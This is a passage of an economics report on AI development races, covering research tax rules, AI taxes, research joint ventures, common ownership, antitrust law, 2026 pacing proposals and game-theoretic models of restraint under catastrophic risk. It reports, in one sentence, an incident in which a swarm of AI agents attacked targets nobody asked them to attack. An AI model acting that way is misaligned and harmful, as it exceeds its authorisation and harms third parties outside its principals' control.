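From 2022 to 2024, companies in the United States had to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years. At the example's 10% discount rate and the 21% corporate tax rate, the delay amounted to a tax of about 5% on research. A law passed in July 2025 restored the immediate deduction, which makes the corporate tax roughly neutral for a company with enough profit to use it. A separate credit makes the net effect a subsidy. Under the simpler of its two versions, a company gets back 14% of its qualifying research spending above half its recent average. A 14% subsidy on all research in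 the three-firm example would raise the pace from 0.145 to about 0.157 and total spending from 30 million to 35 million.

The 2025 law also lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment, including AI chips, in the first year. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) point out that when a company can write off equipment faster than it wears out and also deduct loan interest, the tax on a debt-financed investment can become a subsidy. Ramzanali (2026) writes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that preferential tax policies partly fund the AI boom.

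By 2025, more than 30 American states also exempted data-centre equipment from sales tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Ohio and Utah have moved to limit their incentives or attach conditions to them, and that Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. These changes respond mainly to electricity bills and other local costs, but they also remove part of a subsidy that helps developers move faster.

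### Taxes on AI

Most proposals for taxing AI aim to raise money or to make up for lost jobs, and few mention racing. Some would still affect it:

| Tax | What the government charges for | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Computing tax | Chips or computing time | New models and ordinary use |
| Data-centre electricity tax | Kilowatt-hours | New models and ordinary use |
| Token tax | AI output sold to final users | Ordinary use |
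| Tradable permits | Computation used to run finished models | Ordinary use |
| Excess-profit tax | Profits above a threshold | The reward for winning |

Korinek and Lockwood prefer to tax tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and that developers bill for. They argue that as long as people remain the main consumers, governments should tax final use and exempt AI development, because a tax on computing power discourages investment in AI. A tax meant to slow a race is supposed to discourage that investment, so their argument for token taxes is also a reason to expect those taxes to do little about racing.

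Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, describe how a token tax would work. The developer would pay a percentage of what it bills each final user, and business use would be exempt. Faivre and Cen object that such a tax would not cover the training of new models, and that developers could shift work to forms of computing that it doesn't cover. The tax would reduce the winner's prize only slightly, by reducing sales or profit margins.

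A computing tax would affect the race much more. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that, in one leading developer's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of computing costs were for something other than serving paying customers. Nearly three quarters of the tax on that developer would therefore fall on research and other internal work. Taxing only training runs would be harder, because developers can move the same chips between research and serving customers. A tax on training would also miss research that uses a finished model, such as when a developer has its own model write research code.

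An electricity tax covers training in any data centre within the government's jurisdiction, but the rates under discussion are low. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) mentions a proposed tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a chip that rents for $2 an hour and draws one kilowatt, including cooling, this adds less than 3% to the cost of computing, compared with the 100% tax on all research costs in the example.

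Bornstein and Bedi propose tradable permits. Each company would receive a free allowance of computation based on its output and how efficiently it should be able to produce it. Efficient companies could sell what they didn't need. The scheme covers only the running of finished models, so a developer could still spend as much as it liked on training the next one.

A tax on excess profits can slow research if it also falls on the return on a risky investment made earlier. Economists usually think of excess profits as money a firm would not have needed in order to do the work, and Korinek and Lockwood warn that governments may confuse the two. In the three-firm example, the winner spends about 10 million and earns 100 million, so most of its income could be mistaken for a windfall. All three firms did the research only for the chance of that income, so taxing it would slow them all.

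Several proposals reached Congress in 2026. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes plans for token taxes and for an excise tax on data centres' energy. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a bill that would spend the revenue on housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Senator Mark Kelly's bill shows how hard it is to define what to tax. It puts a price on "computational processing" but measures this in units of 10 kilobytes of data (Leahey, 2026). Depending on the model, the same 10 kilobytes can require very little computation or an enormous amount, so the charge would be a poor guide to how much a developer spends on speed.

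### Expensive computing and safety

Slower developers are not necessarily safer ones. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. A higher price leads them to buy less for both purposes. For identical developers, this makes a safe outcome more likely only if

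θ > α/β

Here α measures how quickly safety improves with computing power, and β measures how quickly performance does. θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe, so a 1% gain in performance lowers safety by about θ%.

Suppose that safety and performance each grow with the square root of computing power, so α/β = 1. If a tax leads every developer to cut the computing power it uses for each to a quarter, performance halves. If θ is 2, the odds of avoiding disaster then double, because the weaker systems are much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, those odds fall by about 30%, because the loss of safety research matters more than the drop in performance.

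A discount for one developer can also raise or lower the risk of disaster. A small discount may intensify the race and make a disaster more likely. A very large one leaves rivals unable to compete, so the favoured developer can win easily and spend its remaining resources on safety. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by computer at many settings of their model but didn't prove them. Developers also can't enter or leave the race in the model, so it can't show what happens if a tax drives one out.

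A government could exempt safety research from the tax, but it would then have to distinguish safety research from other research. Developers would have a strong incentive to label other research as safety research, and some safety work also makes models more capable.

### Moving abroad

Firms can easily escape a tax on research if they can move the research to another country. Irwin and colleagues cite evidence that innovative firms tend to move to countries with lower tax rates. Their token tax avoids much of this problem because it depends on where the customer is, and customers rarely move to avoid a tax like this. A training run has no customer, and a developer can carry it out in any country with enough chips and electricity. The taxes that are hardest to escape by moving therefore mostly do not fall on the race to invent first.

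Existing law already discourages some relocation of research abroad. American companies must still spread the deduction for foreign research over 15 years, which at a 10% discount rate is equivalent to a tax of about 12%. A 100% tax on domestic research would easily outweigh this deterrent.

The main reply is that a government can collect the tax from the companies that supply the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that computing power is unusually easy to govern because the chips are physical, countable and made by very few companies. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. A tax on each chip as it leaves the supplier would apply wherever the data centre was. In August 2025, Nvidia and its rival AMD set a partial precedent by agreeing to give the US government 15% of their revenue from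 certain AI chips sold in China. That charge falls only on competitors who buy in China, but a tax meant to slow the whole race would have to cover sales everywhere.

The tax would not apply to chips already in data centres, but this matters less when the stock grows quickly. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the tax would have covered about three quarters of it after one year.

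The supplier might absorb part of the tax. A monopolist facing straight-line demand passes on only half of a per-unit tax, so the government would have to set the tax at twice the price increase it wanted. Developers could also buy chips from suppliers outside the agreement or use their existing chips more efficiently. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American export limits led to such efficiency at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that matched leading models at a fraction of their computing cost. A tax on chips alone would encourage the same response, and developers would use some of the money saved on computing to hire researchers to find faster methods.

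## Joint research and shared ownership

A research joint venture gives the firms a common interest, whereas a tax or a weaker patent leaves them as rivals. Suppose the three firms in the example run their laboratories as one programme, sell the product through a single company and divide the profit. It no longer matters to them which laboratory finishes first, so the contest motive disappears and their only reason to hurry is to earn the 100 million sooner.

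They will then go slightly too slowly. Like the patent owner in Kitch's proposal who directs all three laboratories, the venture runs each at about 0.085 instead of the efficient 0.10, because it collects only 100 million of the 150 million the invention is worth. The loss is small here, since society's net gain is still just under 98 million.

Replacing the race with a joint venture becomes worse for society as the benefits to outsiders grow. If the invention is worth more than about 205 million to society, the joint venture does worse than the race, even though the race is too fast until the value reaches 390 million. At a value of 600 million, the joint venture would leave society about 38 million worse off than the race.

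The venture is also hard to sustain. At a pace of 0.085, a firm that could secretly speed up and keep the patent for itself would gain 2.7 times what the extra pace cost. Recruiting all three firms is difficult too. If only two join, they slow to about 0.115 and the outsider speeds up to about 0.15. The outsider then expects about 21 million, the same as if it joined, while the two members expect about 18 million each.

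The partners can also share the invention itself, so that each may sell the product. The amounts in the table are in millions and are again based on straight-line demand.

| | Pace | Expected wait (years) | Research spending | Profit of each firm | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free racing | 0.145 | 2.3 | 30 | 17 | 92 |
| Joint budget, one seller | 0.085 | 3.9 | 10 | 21 | 98 |
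| Separate budgets, shared invention, three sellers | 0.046 | 7.2 | 3 | 14 | 106 |
| Joint budget, shared invention, three sellers | 0.075 | 4.4 | 8 | 15 | 122 |

Sharing the invention without agreeing on research budgets produces the longest wait for it, because each firm hopes another will do the work. Society does best when the partners set budgets together and then compete for customers, although the firms themselves would do better if they also avoided that competition.

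### When joint decisions speed research up

In a patent race, one firm's success leaves its rivals without the prize, so partners who take each other's losses into account always slow down. Other research helps rivals, because they learn from it. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, worked out which effect is larger when there is no patent to race for.

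In their model, two firms do research to lower their production costs, and then each decides how much to sell. A fraction β of each firm's cost reduction leaks to the other for free. Let m be the gap between the highest price any buyer would pay and the original unit cost, x the firm's own cost reduction and y its rival's. The firm's profit before research costs is proportional to the square of

m + (2 − β)x + (2β − 1)y

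The result depends on the last term. If less than half of an improvement leaks (β < 0.5), the rival's research hurts the firm, mainly by making the rival a stronger competitor. Partners who maximise joint profit then do less research than they would separately. If more than half leaks, the rival's research helps the firm, and partners do more.

In *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992) distinguished agreeing on research budgets from sharing results. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's formulas show why the difference matters. Suppose m is $10, each $1 increase in price loses one sale, and cutting unit cost by x dollars requires 1.5x² dollars of research. The table shows how far each firm's unit cost falls, including the savings from what it learns from the other firm.

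| | 20% leaks without an agreement | 80% leaks without an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Separate research | $1.90 | $1.90 |
| Joint budgets only | $1.19 | $3.16 |
| Full sharing, separate budgets | $1.74 | $1.74 |
| Full sharing, joint budgets | $4.21 | $4.21 |

Full sharing raises β to 1. If the firms still set their own budgets, each can rely on the other's research instead of doing its own, and progress slows. If they also set budgets together, each takes the benefit to the other into account and does much more research. Kamien and colleagues ranked the two arrangements the same way. In their model, a venture that shared results but left budgets separate slowed technical progress and raised prices compared with independent research. A venture that shared results and set budgets jointly gave consumers and firms together the largest gain when firms competed on quantity, and in most cases when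 they competed on price.

A single venture for the whole industry isn't always best, though. Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, found that splitting it into exactly two rival ventures would sometimes lower prices further.

In a correction to their article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) suggested that knowledge leaks more from general, early-stage research than from the development of a specific product, and more easily when products are standardised. So a joint venture is more likely to speed up basic research and to slow down the final development before a product launch.

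Whether slowing research is good depends on the model. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's, firms always do less research than would be efficient, so an agreement to do even less is harmful. Amir, Garcia and colleagues, in *R&D as a Prisoner's Dilemma and R&D-Avoiding Cartels*, describe firms as trapped when little research leaks to rivals. Both would earn more if both cut research, but consumers gain because they don't. A joint venture that slows research is a remedy only if the race fails the test in the first section.

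### What SEMATECH did to research spending

The best-studied joint venture is SEMATECH, which 14 American chip makers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed in 1987 to improve manufacturing methods. Its budget was about $200 million a year, just under half of it from the government. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and could still do its own research.

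Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested two explanations of the venture's purpose. If it committed members to research that each would otherwise have left to the others, their total research spending should have risen, by at most 1% of sales. If it kept the 14 members from duplicating each other's research, their total spending should have fallen.

Membership of a chip research consortium lowered firms' own research spending by between 1.0 and 1.8% of sales, according to a comparison of members with non-members based on accounts from 71 chip firms between 1970 and 1993. The comparison allowed for each firm's usual spending, its age and the state of the industry. At 1.4% of sales, the saving was about $300 million a year, or about 12% of what the members would otherwise have spent.

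A saving of this size is plausible because so many firms used the same results. SEMATECH had 14 members and the government roughly matched their contributions, so each dollar of SEMATECH's research had to replace only about nine cents of each member's own research spending.

The estimate is uncertain, partly because the data covered only six of the 14 members and firms chose whether to join. Members' spending rose from 10.5% to 11.4% of sales after 1987, so the "cut" is relative to non-members, whose spending rose more. Irwin and Klenow also asked the members directly. Of the five that replied, three reported no effect on their research budgets and two reported savings. A later review, *SEMATECH Revisited*, calls the measured effect small and only marginally significant.

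Even at face value, the result is evidence about duplication more than haste. SEMATECH put no limit on members' own research, and it worked on manufacturing methods that all of them needed, so they could save money without slowing down. Irwin and Klenow couldn't tell whether productivity changed. They also point out that if sharing research saves money, firms have a reason to do it without a subsidy.

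SEMATECH had the membership problem too. Smaller firms complained about the fees, and three members left in 1992 and 1993 because they disliked its shift towards grants for equipment makers. At first, it also made suppliers wait a year before selling non-members equipment developed with its help. Such a rule widens the gap in rewards between members and outsiders, so it could intensify the race between them.

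### Investors who own stakes in rivals

Shared ownership is a milder form of joint venture. In the first section, a firm that raised its pace by a percentage point paid 1.36 million and gained the same amount, but 1.01 million of that gain came from its rivals. For an investor with equal stakes in all three firms, the gain is only the remaining 0.35 million, which is less than the 1.36 million cost, so the investor would rather the firm didn't speed up.

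The effect depends on how much weight managers give to rivals' profits. If they value each rival's profit at w times their own, the contest motive shrinks to (1 − w) times its former size. In the example, a weight of a quarter slows the firms to a pace of about 0.13 and removes about half the waste. Reaching the efficient pace takes a weight of three quarters, which is close to a merger.

Li, Liu and Taylor (2023), in *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*, studied shared investors in drug start-ups, using early clinical projects funded by venture capital firms. The sample covered 1,045 projects at 481 American start-ups, 39% of which shared an investor with a close competitor, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The researchers found that after a competitor made progress on a similar drug, a start-up was less likely to advance its own project or raise more money if the two shared an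 investor.

In 2012, for example, the venture firm NEA had stakes in two Boston companies testing obesity drugs, Rhythm and Intarcia. When Rhythm reached the second phase of trials, NEA stopped funding Intarcia, which dropped its obesity drug and turned to diabetes.

These investors let the race run until one company leads, then stop funding the other. This saves the most money where trials are expensive, and the effect was stronger there. It was also stronger where there were few other competitors, which suggests that investors also wanted market power. Drug categories with more shared ownership produced more approved drugs per dollar of venture funding, but this is only a correlation. The study concludes that the benefits to society probably outweigh the harm.

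Newer work suggests that the order of investment matters. Mario Leccese finds that start-ups whose investor had already backed a company in the same business area raise more money than start-ups that don't share an investor with a competitor. The company backed first benefits if the competing investment comes in the same year, but otherwise loses out. A shared investor may therefore drop the older company and back a newer rival, which then continues the race.

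### Cross-holdings among AI developers

AI developers have overlapping owners too, many of which are also their suppliers. After OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it. A month later, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and the chip designer Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. Nvidia had already bought shares in OpenAI and in Elon Musk's xAI. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google, which develops its own Gemini models, owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025.

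These stakes give their owners little formal say over the pace of research. Google's shares in Anthropic came with no votes or board seat. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints the directors. A drug investor can end a project by refusing to fund the next round, particularly since other venture firms often don't step in. A leading AI developer, however, has many other sources of money.

The suppliers have more influence through computing power, since a developer can't train a large model without chips and data centres. But they have little reason to use that influence to slow anyone down. Suppose a chip supplier owned 10% of each firm in the three-firm example, received half of all research spending and kept half of that as profit. If the firms slowed from free racing to the efficient pace, the supplier's shares would gain about 0.9 million and its chip business would lose about 3.9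 million. It would need to own about 42% of every developer to prefer the slower pace.

Google differs because it is itself in the race. In a race between three equal firms, a 14% stake in one rival would reduce its motive to beat its rivals by only 7%. Current cross-holdings therefore probably do little to slow AI research, and shareholders that are also suppliers profit from more spending on speed.

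### How a research agreement becomes a cartel

The main danger of joint research is that the partners also stop competing for customers. In the example, three competing sellers earn 75 million between them, while a monopoly earns 100 million. If the partners act as a monopoly, the invention arrives about six months sooner because they have more to gain from it, but society's net gain falls from 122 million to 98 million.

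Members of a joint research venture can charge the monopoly price without discussing prices. Suppose the venture owns the patent, charges each member a royalty equal to a monopolist's markup on every unit sold, and divides the proceeds equally. Each member then finds it profitable to charge the monopoly price, though the arrangement looks like an ordinary licence on paper.

In *Collusion through Joint R&D*, Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2010) looked for signs of collusion in American research ventures by studying members' market shares. Members should take customers from outsiders if a venture lowers their costs, but lose share if they collude by cutting output to raise prices. On average, membership made no significant difference to market share. Ventures between firms that didn't compete raised members' shares, while large networks of ventures between direct competitors lowered them. These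 losses began when a network included about 18% of a firm's direct competitors.

*Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* (Sovinsky, 2022) studies a 1993 change in Department of Justice policy that made it much easier for a cartel member to escape prosecution by confessing first. The change made price-fixing riskier but did not affect the benefits of joint research. Even so, the probability of joining a research venture fell by 41% among computer and chip makers, 34% in telecommunications and 33% in oil refining.

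The estimates depend heavily on how the market is defined, ranging from 21% to 90% for computers and chips. They show only that firms became less keen to join, not that the ventures had raised prices. But some research partners have fixed prices. Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty to fixing the price of memory chips and paid more than $732 million in fines, while Micron, another conspirator, got amnesty. The companies had worked together in several research ventures, and Micron had belonged to SEMATECH.

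To keep the venture from acting as a cartel, every member should have its own right to sell the product and should pay for the research through a fixed contribution instead of a royalty on each sale. Engineers can exchange test results without seeing prices, customer lists or launch dates. Members should be able to leave and to do their own research. Keeping some rivals out of the venture also helps, since they can undercut it, but then part of the race continues.

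### What competition law allows

American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal regardless of the justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 requires courts to apply the rule of reason to research joint ventures, and Congress extended the act to joint production in 1993. Winning plaintiffs in antitrust cases normally collect three times their losses, but if the partners have notified the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission of their venture, plaintiffs collect only their actual losses plus legal costs.

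The protection has large gaps. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), the law excludes agreements that restrict how members market or distribute products, agreements that divide up customers, and any exchange of information about prices, costs or sales that the research doesn't reasonably require. The limit on damages covers only the activities the partners disclosed.

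According to Sovinsky, the authorities mainly look at whether a joint venture would let its members slow the pace of research or narrow its scope. The law therefore treats as a harm the very effect that a joint venture against racing is meant to have. Partners can defend a venture by showing that it avoids duplication or produces something new, but arguing that they were all going too fast is a much weaker defense.

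Guidelines from 2000 gave small ventures some reassurance, because the authorities would normally not challenge a research venture if at least three other independent teams could do similar work. The authorities withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) shows that the revision was still under way in July.

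A 2023 European Union regulation exempts research agreements between competitors in advance if their combined market share is no more than 25% and all of them have full access to the final results. They lose the exemption if they fix prices, limit output or stop each other from doing independent research in the same field after the joint work ends. The access rule pushes partners towards the last row of the joint-venture table, where everyone can sell the invention. The market-share limit may exclude the leading AI developers, depending on how regulators define the market.

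Felstead thinks most joint safety work by AI developers, such as testing each other's models or reporting accidents, would survive under existing American law, but that fear of a lawsuit discourages it. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise sees more room for such work than the public debate suggests. An agreement to pause development is much riskier, because a court could treat it as a restriction on output. Felstead proposes several changes:

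- Congress could amend the cooperative research law to protect pauses that respond to a specific danger, as long as they are temporary, public and open to review.
- A separate exemption could cover the exchange of information about serious AI risks, modelled on a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks.
- The authorities could issue new guidelines with a safe harbour for joint safety research.
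- Developers could ask the Department of Justice in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan.

None of these would protect a venture formed only to save money on racing. The last two would also leave developers open to lawsuits from customers, who don't have to follow the government's guidelines. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports one such lawsuit, filed in September 2026 over an alleged agreement to slow AI development.

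## Agreements on pace among AI developers

A common pace rule caps every firm's speed but changes nothing else about the race. Unlike partners in a joint venture, each firm keeps its own laboratory and ideas, and the winner keeps the whole prize. In the three-firm example, a cap at the efficient pace of 0.10 would save society about 6 million and leave each firm about 3 million better off.

The prize gap stays as wide as before, so every firm still has a reason to cheat. If one firm secretly ran at 0.155, its most profitable pace while the others obeyed, it would expect to gain about 2.5 million more than by obeying. The expected penalty has to exceed that amount, so if inspectors catch one cheat in four, the fine must be more than 10 million.

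A firm can also slow down alone, but it would earn less. If one of the three ran at 0.10, the other two would speed up slightly, to 0.15. The cautious firm's expected profit would fall from 17 million to about 15 million, while each rival's would rise to about 19 million. Society would gain about 2 million, a third of the gain from a rule covering all three.

### What a rule could limit

Pace is a single number in the model, but no regulator can read it off a real laboratory. A rule for AI developers has to limit something that stands in for it:

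- **Computing power for research.** Inspectors can count chips, but developers get more out of the same chips as their methods improve.
- **Capability.** A developer may not go past a set level of ability until it shows that its safeguards are adequate. This limits the thing people worry about, but it requires an agreed way to measure ability.
- **Dates.** A developer must wait a set time before it releases a model, or before it uses the model to build the next one. Waiting periods are easy to write down. A delay that applies only to release leaves research inside the company free to continue.

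### The proposals of 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes his reply as "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, shared this view but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing, according to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026).

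Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, took up the call in September. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, he wrote, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. He thought that an extra year or two, spent on making models safe, could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

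- Each leading developer gives outside evaluators the access that an employee would have.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of other large AI companies supported the call.

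The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. It covers six companies and provides for audits, but it sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so a company can comply fully and still race. The audits would make a later limit easier to enforce.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most advanced models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic itself will wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve the next one, and that it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei's proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days instead of 14.

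If a developer needs 120 days to build a new model once the previous one can help, a 14-day wait of this kind would reduce the number of new models per year by about 10%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce it by 33–43%. These are upper limits, because staff can do other useful work while they wait.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the news. In the race model, a firm that slows down alone loses money, so investors may have expected rivals to slow down too, or a law to require it. They may also have liked something else in the announcement.

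Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made their own proposal on the same day. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes it as a series of ceilings on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each ceiling. The suggested measure is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that the score leaves out much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily manipulate it. A ceiling on the score would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, because a developer at the ceiling could use it to make a model more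 capable without improving its text prediction.

### Do the limits protect the leaders?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh mention two other critics, Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

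The race model partly supports these critics. All three firms earn more under a cap, so a firm's backing for one is no evidence that the public would benefit. If the firms chose the cap themselves, they would set it at 0.085, as a joint venture would, which is slightly too low.

The type of limit affects whether the leader keeps its lead. If every developer may improve by the same amount each year, the leader stays ahead for as long as the rule lasts. A ceiling on capability holds back only the developers that have reached it, so the others can catch up. Because the leader gives up more under a ceiling, its support for a ceiling is more convincing than its support for a yearly limit.

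### When rivals hold back without a government

Firms might slow down without any rule if a disaster would ruin them too. Fudenberg and Koh's two papers work out when this happens.

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Progress raises a firm's own profit and lowers its rival's. It also risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever, and this risk depends only on how far the leader has advanced. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from the technology they have.

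In one of the paper's examples, with its rates read as yearly, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers it at 25% a year, and disaster strikes after an average of one year of racing. With a discount rate of 10%, each firm is worth ten times its current yearly profit if both stop, but only 1.2 times if both race forever. A firm that stops alone is worth 0.7 times its current yearly profit.

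If each firm can see at once that the other has stopped, both stop immediately. The first to stop knows that its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too, because the danger of continuing outweighs the extra profit. If disaster were much less likely, at a rate of 30% a year, each firm would continue whatever the other did.

Rivalry makes firms stop development later. In another of the paper's examples, the technology becomes more dangerous as it advances, and customers favour the firm with the better product. The leading firm stops after 1.9 to 3.5 years of development. If the two firms split the market evenly regardless of product quality, they would stop after 1.0 years. A smaller reward for being ahead therefore makes restraint easier.

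*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that firms can slow down, pause and restart development, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Under these assumptions, there is danger only while the best AI model is ahead of what safety research can handle. Firms can either race at full speed or move only as fast as safety research does.

Suppose that full-speed progress adds 20% a year to a firm's own profit and takes 10% from its rival's, and that safety research moves half as fast as the firms can. The result depends on the yearly risk of disaster once models are ahead of safety, which is constant in this example:

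| Risk of disaster | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | They race, and lasting joint restraint is impossible |
| 5–10% a year | Racing and pacing are both stable, depending on what each firm expects of the other |
| Above 10% a year | Pacing is stable, and racing regardless of the danger is not |

Both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both pace themselves, so they do better by racing if the risk is below 5%, which is the lower limit. The upper limit is the risk above which a firm would slow to the safe pace even if its rival raced no matter what. Slowing would lose the firm half of the 20% growth from its own progress, so it does so only if the risk is above 10%.

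Faster safety research makes restraint easier because firms give up less speed by keeping to the safe pace. If safety research advanced at 90% of the firms' top speed, the limits would fall to 1% and 2%. Spending on safety research can therefore support an agreement as well as make models safer.

In the middle range, a small difference in earnings may decide whether a firm races or slows down. The paper describes a firm with a small lead whose rival keeps racing. If the firm slows down, it earns only about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, but that loss is enough to make it race. If the best model is already far ahead of safety, the leader won't pause, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

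Firms in these models care only about their own profits, so a 4% yearly risk of catastrophe would not restrain them in the example, even though most of the harm would fall on everyone else. Their disregard for that harm is the best argument for a binding rule. The next section covers Gan's estimate of how much a common pace would reduce the danger.

A high risk doesn't always restrain firms either. *Racing to Ruin* also considers a danger that comes from technology the firms already have and remains after they stop. If that danger is severe but steady, firms have no reason to stop, because stopping doesn't reduce it and firms that expect disaster anyway have little left to protect.

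*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic still. In its model, the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, and under some conditions firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so. Making the shared catastrophe larger doesn't slow them down. Its conclusions differ from Fudenberg and Koh's partly because a lead in their models brings higher profits but never control over the rival.

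### Slow detection, distrust and hidden models

A firm that stops first can fall behind until its rival notices. In the *Racing to Ruin* example, endless racing is a stable outcome if the rival takes more than 15 years on average to notice the stop. With shorter delays, both firms still go somewhat too far because each tries to stop second. Delay alone therefore does limited harm when the danger is as great as in this example.

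Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops, whatever the danger, and that noticing a stop takes two years on average. The outcome then depends on how likely each thinks it is that the other is rational:

- Below about 9%, both race until disaster strikes.
- Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may stop together at once or never stop.
- Above 17%, stopping at once remains possible, and endless racing between two rational firms becomes less likely as trust grows. At 50%, its probability is at most about 4%.

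These thresholds are low because racing is close to suicidal in the example. If disaster took an average of 20 months to arrive instead of 12, firms would need to put the chance at about 38%.

Faster detection can make it harder for firms to stop racing. If a firm can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, it loses little by racing on until it has proof, but if both wait for proof, neither stops. With trust at about 8%, rational firms can stop together if detection takes less than seven months or more than about 2.3 years, but not if it takes between the two. So a modest improvement in monitoring may not help, especially if the firms are supposed to stop on the same day.

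Hidden models cause a related problem. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm can race in secret until it deploys the result, and by the time its rival responds, the first firm has a lasting lead. No agreement survives when risk is low, while restraint survives at high risk however long models stay hidden, and at intermediate risk only if they are hidden briefly enough. In the earlier example, with a yearly risk of 6% and a discount rate of 15%, firms can sustain pacing if models stay hidden for no more than about two years. With a risk of 5.5%, the limit is about one year. If profits, risks and discounting all ran ten times as fast, the two-year limit would fall to about two and a half months.

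A rule that only delays release could therefore backfire by keeping models hidden for longer. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside each company could reveal internal progress before deployment. Anthropic has taken this step. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* presents a model in which even good verification, though it slows the race during development, destabilizes the final stage, when one developer may try to break away.

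### More firms, more speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or surpass people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of disaster rises.

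A simplified example shows how this works. The winner earns 100 million unless there is a disaster, which costs every firm 100 million. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed. The chance that the winner causes a disaster equals the share of its own resources that it spent on speed. Each firm then chooses the split that suits it best:

| Firms | Share of the pool spent on speed | Risk of disaster | Expected payoff of each firm |
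|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% | +20 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 29% | 29% | −14 |

With more than three firms, every firm expects to lose from the race but races anyway. If one of the five firms dropped out, the other four would still race, and the firm that left would expect to lose 27 million instead of 14 million. UChicago Harris (2026), the researchers' own policy school, offers this as one reason heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it. Companies may also support common rules because the rules relieve the pressure on them, which is a kinder explanation than the one critics give.

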